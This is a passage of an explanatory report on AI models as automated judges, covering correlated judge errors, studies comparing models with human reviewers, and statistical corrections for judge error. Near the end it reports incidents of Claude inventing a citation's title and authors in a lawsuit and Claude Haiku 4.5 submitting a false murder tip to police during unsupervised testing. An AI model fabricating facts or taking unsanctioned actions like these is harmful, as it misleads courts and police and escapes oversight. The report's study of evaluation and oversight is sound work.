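Using a judge from another company removes the most direct form of this bias, but the two models can still share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that shared mistakes are common even across companies. For example, if the model drafting replies misreads a returns policy, a judge that misreads it the same way will approve the reply.

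### Why a panel of judges adds little

One way to compensate for an unreliable judge is to ask several and take a majority vote. How much this helps depends on whether the judges make their mistakes on the same answers. Researchers measure this as an error correlation, usually written ρ, which is 0 when one judge's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely, and 1 when the judges are always right or wrong together.

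Yang and colleagues measured this correlation by asking the same judge repeatedly, with some randomness in its answers. On LLMBar it was 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models. A standard formula converts n correlated votes into the number of independent votes that would be worth as much:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Nine votes with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.7), or about 1.4 independent votes. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 1.43 here. At a correlation of 0.97, nine votes are equivalent to 1.03 independent votes.

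Correlation between votes has just as large an effect on accuracy. If a judge is right on 80% of pairs and its votes are independent, a majority of nine will be right 98% of the time. With a correlation of 0.7, the statistical model that Yang and colleagues use gives about 81%, so the company would pay for nine calls to gain about one percentage point.

Their measurements support this model. Predictions were typically off by about 8 points on LLMBar and 9 on the general questions when they assumed independent votes, but by less than one point when they used the measured correlation.

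One of their examples is less convincing. Taking the majority of five votes raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy on LLMBar only from 46.3% to 48.2%, which they present as a sign of correlated errors. But when a judge is right less than half the time, the majority of several independent votes is even less accurate than a single vote. Five independent votes would have lowered this model's accuracy to about 43%.

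These correlations are for one judge asked many times, and a panel of different models should do better. Yang and colleagues found that mixed panels also fell short of what independent votes would achieve, but they do not report a correlation for them. Feng and colleagues report that panels improved results by up to 15%, but judges score higher on their measures by not contradicting themselves, which a panel can do while still being wrong.

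Letting judges debate can change many more verdicts. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate for up to three rounds. When a small Qwen3 model debated the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 24 points to 89.7%. GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% on its own, so using it without the debate would have worked just as well. The software also replaced any verdict it couldn't read with a default or an earlier verdict and didn't record how often, so some of the apparent improvement may not have come from the debate.

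### Judging research proposals

Work is hardest to judge when nobody can mark it objectively. AI companies hope to automate some of their safety research, which would require models that can tell a promising proposal from a poor one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can do this.

A research team had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments and asked ten researchers in the field to score them from 1 to 5. Four of the ten read each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. According to Anthropic's summary, the team had to rely on human opinion because this kind of work has no other standard, so it looked for cases where people agreed.

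Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions to find out why researchers disagreed. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23%, the two had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and in 21% they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty.

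The team then kept only pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, and the team treated that researcher's preference as the right answer. Scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person matched this preference 77% of the time.

On the same pairs, the models scored between 41% and 60%. Guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so only the best result, from Claude Fable 5, was distinguishable from guessing, and only narrowly. The 77% for people, like the models' scores, comes only from pairs with a clear favourite. On an ordinary pair of proposals, one researcher's opinion would also be a poor predictor of another's.

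Some of the models' failures had identifiable causes. The probability a model gave for one proposal being better than another changed by up to 25 percentage points when their order was swapped. The models also gave too much weight to the question that each proposal was meant to answer, despite instructions in the rubric not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs of proposals that shared a question, but there were only 18 such pairs. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at low effort and 60% at maximum effort.

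A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objects that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little and could not search the web. Both might do better with more time and information. But a company that uses a model to sort thousands of proposals will probably not give it much time or information.

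*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) reports a rerun with three newer models, which did no better. GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance, and the other two scored near chance.

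## How much human checking can automated evaluation replace?

An automated judge can be worth using even if it makes mistakes, because the people it would replace make mistakes too. A fair evaluation compares it with the checking that people actually do.

Suppose the company's model drafts replies to all 10,000 complaint letters. One person spending two minutes on each reply would need about eight weeks of full-time work to read them all, while a judge model could grade them overnight. Specialists cost far more; Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, cite a rate of up to $500 an hour for labelling by an oncologist.

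*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of automated evaluation, adds that developers often need to evaluate models continuously during training, and that disagreement between human raters makes results hard to reproduce. *EuroExec* (2026) concludes that human evaluation is best for open-ended tasks but acknowledges that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers. Newer models also become harder to add to the comparison over time because the original experts are no longer available.

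A judge can also find rare faults that a small sample would miss. Suppose ten of the 10,000 replies promise a refund that the company doesn't offer. A person who reads 200 replies at random has only an 18% chance of seeing any of them. A judge that passes 90% of good replies and rejects 70% of bad ones would reject about 1,000 replies, including seven of the ten. A person could then find those seven by reading only the rejected replies.

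### What human reviewers miss

People make errors even on simple tasks. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) used a set of small photographs with known correct labels. The average person labelled 94% of them correctly.

Experts miss more when a task requires judgement. In *Survey question evaluation at scale* (Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues, 2026), an expert checked 118 draft survey questions against a standard list of 27 possible problems, such as vague wording or a missing answer option. Two other experts checked 30 of the same questions. All three had more than 20 years' experience, but any two agreed on only about 72% of decisions. The published rates imply that one of the other experts found about half of the problems the first had flagged, and the other about 60%. There is no answer key, so some of the first expert's flags may have been unnecessary.

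These people worked without seeing a model's answer. People who review a model's work see its answer first and may approve it too readily, as some people in the MT-Bench study may have done when they were willing to switch to GPT-4's choice.

In a 2025 lawsuit, a human reviewer missed a language model's mistake. Anthropic's lawyers asked Claude to format a citation to a real article in a statistics journal. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic is forced to apologize after Claude undercuts its legal team*, Claude gave the right link, year and journal but invented the article's title and authors. A manual review missed this and several other citation errors, and the citation reached the court in an expert's testimony. The opposing lawyers found the problem. Following the link and comparing the title would have exposed the error, but reviewers have little reason to check a citation that is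 mostly right.

### Where a judge fails with the model

Replacing a tired reviewer with an automated judge helps only if the judge catches the problems the reviewer would have caught. Roberts and colleagues also gave the survey questions to GPT-4, which flagged an average of 3.5 problems per question, compared with the expert's 12.1. GPT-4 agreed with the expert on 63% of the decisions, while a program that never flagged anything would have agreed on 55%.

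The same rates imply that GPT-4 found about 23% of the problems the expert had flagged, while the students who wrote the questions found about 36%. GPT-4 did especially badly on sensitive questions, which people may not answer honestly. It flagged 8% of the possible problems of this kind, while the expert flagged 46%. If people reviewed only what GPT-4 flagged, they would never see most of the problems.

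In May 2026, the researchers tried Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model than GPT-4, on the smaller set. It found about 37% of the problems the first expert had found, roughly as many as the students did. The two models agreed with each other on 83% of decisions, more often than the experts agreed among themselves, but they agreed with the experts on only 69%. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that they are right. Roberts and colleagues still think models can help to appraise questions at scale, which is reasonable if the alternative is no review at all.

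A judge model's mistakes are harder to detect when developers test it against labels produced by a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested a judge of code quality on 54 folders of code. Human experts had scored 15, and a model calibrated against those experts had labelled the other 39. Most of the reported agreement is therefore between two models from the same family, which the paper acknowledges is a real weakness.

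### Correcting a judge's pass rate

If a judge's error rates are known, simple arithmetic can correct its overall pass rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) makes this correction with a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978.

Let θ be the true share of good replies. The judge's sensitivity, q1, is the share of good replies that it passes. Its specificity, q0, is the share of bad replies that it rejects. The replies it passes are a mixture of good ones it correctly accepted and bad ones it missed, so its raw pass rate is

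p = q1·θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) ÷ (q0 + q1 − 1).

The table shows the raw pass rate for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7.

| Replies that are really good | Replies the judge passes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 36% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |

This judge makes bad models look better than they are and good models look worse. It also makes progress look smaller. If the company improves its drafting model from 50% good replies to 90%, the judge's pass rate rises by only 24 points.

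The company can estimate the judge's error rates by having a person grade some of the same replies. Suppose the person grades 200 replies chosen at random and finds 100 good and 100 bad. The judge had passed 90 of the good ones and rejected 70 of the bad ones. If the judge passes 60% of all 10,000 replies, the corrected estimate of the share of good replies is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 50%.

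### The uncertainty that correction adds

Those 200 labels give only a rough estimate of the judge's error rates, and that uncertainty carries over into the corrected figure. Its variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1] ÷ (q0 + q1 − 1)²,

where n is the number of replies the judge graded, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of bad and good replies that the person graded. Having the judge grade more replies shrinks only the first term. With 10,000 replies that term is already tiny, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

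In this example, the corrected rate has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Using only the person's 200 grades would have given a margin of about 7 points, so including the 10,000 automated judgements made the estimate less precise.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes better use of the same labels. It takes the judge's pass rate on all the replies and adjusts it by the average difference between the person's grades and the judge's on the 200 replies the person graded. It can then take a weighted average of this result and the person's own pass rate, giving the judge less weight if its verdicts predict the person's poorly.

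| Estimate of the share of good replies | Result | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human grades alone | 50% | ±7 points |
| Judge corrected for sensitivity and specificity | 50% | ±9 points |
| PPI with the best weighting | 50% | ±5.5 points |

Lee and colleagues tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. With their correction, none of the seven gave a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to help.

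The required accuracy depends on the share of replies that are good. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and half the replies are good, the condition requires both to exceed about 85%. If 90% of the replies are good, both have to exceed about 93%, so judges have to improve as the models they grade improve.

### When the material changes

An important advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction over PPI is that it still works if the share of good replies changes. Suppose the company keeps its 200 labels and improves its drafting model until 90% of replies are good. If its error rates stay the same, the judge will pass 84% of replies, and the correction will recover the true figure of 90%. The simplest form of PPI would subtract the same 10 points as before and report 74%.

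Neither method is safe if the judge's error rates change. If the new model's bad replies are more persuasive, for example, the judge's specificity might fall from 0.7 to 0.5. If half the replies are still good, the judge will then pass 70% of them, and a correction based on the old labels will put the share of good replies at 67% instead of 50%. The company would see a large improvement that hadn't happened. Only having a person grade some of the new replies would reveal the error.

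Even a perfect correction fixes only the average. In the original example, the judge passes 6,000 of the 10,000 replies, and 1,500 of those are bad. The correction can estimate how many bad replies passed, but it can't identify them. A manager can therefore use it to compare two models, but not to keep the bad replies from reaching 1,500 customers.

### Making human labels go further

An estimate of a judge's error rate can be far off when it is based on very few labels. If a person finds ten bad replies and the judge has passed three of them, its true rate of passing bad replies could easily be 20% or 45%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the human labels to set a plausible range for each error rate. For three out of ten, the range would be about 18% to 49%. The method then looks for the error rates within those ranges, and the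 overall failure rate, that together best fit all the human and automated labels.

This method accepts a little bias to reduce random error. It lowered the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all outputs alike. Doing the calculation separately for groups of outputs, sorted by how confident the judge was, lowered the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. Since squared error usually shrinks in proportion to the number of labels, a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 40% more labels.

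Choosing which items people label can also reduce the number of labels needed to measure how well a judge agrees with people. Unell and colleagues first have several other models score every item and calculate how well the judge agrees with them. They then draw 20 random subsets, pick the one where that agreement is closest to its overall value, and have people label only that subset. This method needed 32.5% fewer human labels than random selection for the same accuracy. But it assumes that if the judge's agreement with other models is typical in a subset, its agreement with people will be typical there too.

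### A limit on what a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how many human labels methods like these can save. If a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, an unbiased method that combines its verdicts with a random sample of human labels can at most halve the number of labels needed, however many verdicts the judge provides.

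The proof depends on the correlation, ρ, between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Even unlimited verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²). Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge is correct no more often than the model it evaluates, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 replies, of which 900 are good, and an automated judge grades 90% of the 1,000 correctly. The judge makes 100 mistakes, as many as the model did. How much the judge helps depends on how many of its mistakes are accepting bad replies and how many are rejecting good ones.

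| The judge's 100 mistakes | What each human label is worth |
|---|---|
| Passes all 100 bad replies | 1 label |
| Passes 50 bad replies and rejects 50 good ones | 1.25 labels |
| Rejects 100 good replies and passes no bad ones | 1.8 labels |

All three judges agree with the truth 90% of the time, so the agreement rate alone doesn't show whether a judge will save any work.

Without human labels, a judge can rank models in reverse order of accuracy. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers serve as the answer key. A perfect model will disagree with the judge on the other 20 questions and score 80. A model that gets the same 80 right but only 10 of the other 20 will match the judge's wrong answers on the remaining 10 and score 90. Among models that get those 80 right, each additional correct answer lowers the score by one point.

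In experiments on multiple-choice questions and MT-Bench, a ground-truth label combined with a model's judgments was worth less than two ground-truth labels alone in nearly every case, and often much less. The exception was when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The judges were models from 2024, but better judges don't remove the limit if the models they evaluate also improve.

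The limit applies only when judging is about as hard as doing the work. Dorner and colleagues also prove a more general version: if a judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model it grades, each expert label could be worth up to 20. Such a judge is plausible where checking is much easier than solving, or where a company uses a strong model to evaluate a cheap one. The same mathematics applies to people, so if crowd workers are less accurate than the model they grade, using their labels also saves at most half of the expert labels.

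### Testing whether a model can replace a person

A company that wants a yes-or-no answer on whether a model can replace its reviewers can compare them directly. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test for this that needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 labelled items.

The researchers leave out one person at a time. For each item, they check whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining people, and a tie counts for both. They then test whether the model does at least as well as the person, with an allowance for the model because it is cheaper. The allowance is 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for trained annotators and 10 for crowd workers. The model passes if it meets this standard against at least half of the people, after a correction for running several tests.

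Suppose the model agrees with the other reviewers at least as well as one reviewer does on 85 of 100 replies, and that reviewer agrees with them at least as well as the model does on 90, so the reviewer is slightly better. The model would still win with the allowance for experts. It wouldn't win with the allowance for crowd workers, because 100 replies are too few to show that the true gap is below 10 points. A model that passes is therefore good enough for its price, but it may still be worse than the expert.

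Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, against ten sets of human labels. On nine of the sets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results also varied within a single task. When labelling photographs of skin lesions, all the models passed for colour features but had trouble with shape features, such as whether a lesion was symmetrical.

The test requires the same people to label many of the same items, which is often impractical. AltRA-Test, released in November 2026, removes this requirement. For each item, it takes three human labels, replaces one with the model's, and measures how well the resulting three agree. By default, the model passes if the replacement increases disagreement by no more than 10%, with allowance for chance. In simulations where the right labels were known, about 100 items were usually enough.

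Omar and colleagues applied it to 18 models and 20 datasets. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 cases, or 35%. With the best of up to five prompting methods for each case, they passed in 47%, though trying several methods gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method.

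The task mattered more than the prompt. Every model passed when labelling opinions in restaurant reviews, and none passed on hate speech or persuasiveness. On a dataset about loneliness, the agreement score between people was 0.90, where 1 is perfect. Swapping in a single label from the best model reduced the score to 0.61.

Where the right answers were known, the test worked well. On the photographs, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But a pass means little if people barely agree, because even random labels can then pass. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

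The test also keeps two people's labels in every group of three. Passing it shows that a model is an acceptable third reviewer, but not that three models could do the job without people, since the models may share the same mistakes.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

A company can replace some human checking by using a model's confidence to decide what reviewers see. Nowak, Borowiack and colleagues reported a test of this in *Automated Quality Assurance for LLM-Assisted Evidence Extraction in Systematic Reviews* in November 2026. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a medical question, and someone has to copy details such as the number of patients and the results from each study into a form. In the test, a model filled in the form. Software then accepted each entry, sent it to a person, or hid it so that the person would fill it in from scratch.

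The researchers set the confidence thresholds on one set of data, aiming for 95% accuracy, and tested them once on 272 new entries.

| What happened to the entry | Entries | Work for a person, where typing one entry counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without a check | 116 | 0 |
| Sent to a person | 154 | 0.25 if right, 1.25 if wrong |
| Hidden and filled in by hand | 2 | 1 |

Five of the accepted entries were wrong, so their accuracy was 95.7%. Overall accuracy was 98.2%, and the process took 75.2% less work than filling in every entry by hand.

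Most of that saving came from having a model, rather than a person, fill in the form. Compared with having a person check every entry, the selective system saved 33.2% of the work. The effort figures imply that the model got about 12% of the 272 entries wrong, or roughly 33. People would have checked about 28 of those, and the other five went through unchecked.

The result depends on the assumption that people correct every error they see. The study replayed past data and didn't observe anyone at work. If reviewers missed one in five of the errors sent to them, overall accuracy would fall to about 96%. The sample is also small, with five errors in 116 accepted entries, so the true error rate could be between about 1% and 10%. All the researchers work for a company, Evidence Prime. They say the method still needs testing on other kinds of review.

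Confidence thresholds can help only with problems that someone already knows to look for. hamel.dev's *Q* (2025), a guide for software developers, recommends that people read raw output before automating anything, because that is how they discover new kinds of failure. If several users complain about "lag", a model might file the complaints under general performance issues, and nobody would notice that slow responses were a recurring problem. The guide also tells developers to hand-check every label they use to test a judge. It lets models do the sorting once people have defined the categories.

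### Two failures that reached the outside world

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, and asked the police to get in touch.

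The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. A person who saw the model's tip to the police before it was sent would almost certainly have stopped it, but nobody was reviewing the model's actions one at a time. The police website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Officials did not explain why, so this may have been luck.

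Anthropic discovered the false homicide tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (Hindustan Times) reports that Anthropic ended the automated testing process and added another validation step for future tests. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) describes another case from the same Anthropic report, in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

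Automated checks can also miss a fault that affects many answers at once. In August and early September 2025, three separate technical failures made Claude's answers worse. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained stray characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic's internal checks missed the problems at first, and that the company identified them only after many users complained. The symptoms differed between models and platforms, which made the causes hard to find. Anthropic said it would introduce more sensitive tests and continuous monitoring.

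Regular human grading might have caught a drop like this sooner, but only if the drop was large. Graders who check 200 answers a week can't reliably tell whether 90% or 87% of all answers are good, although at a million answers a day that difference would mean 30,000 more bad answers each day.
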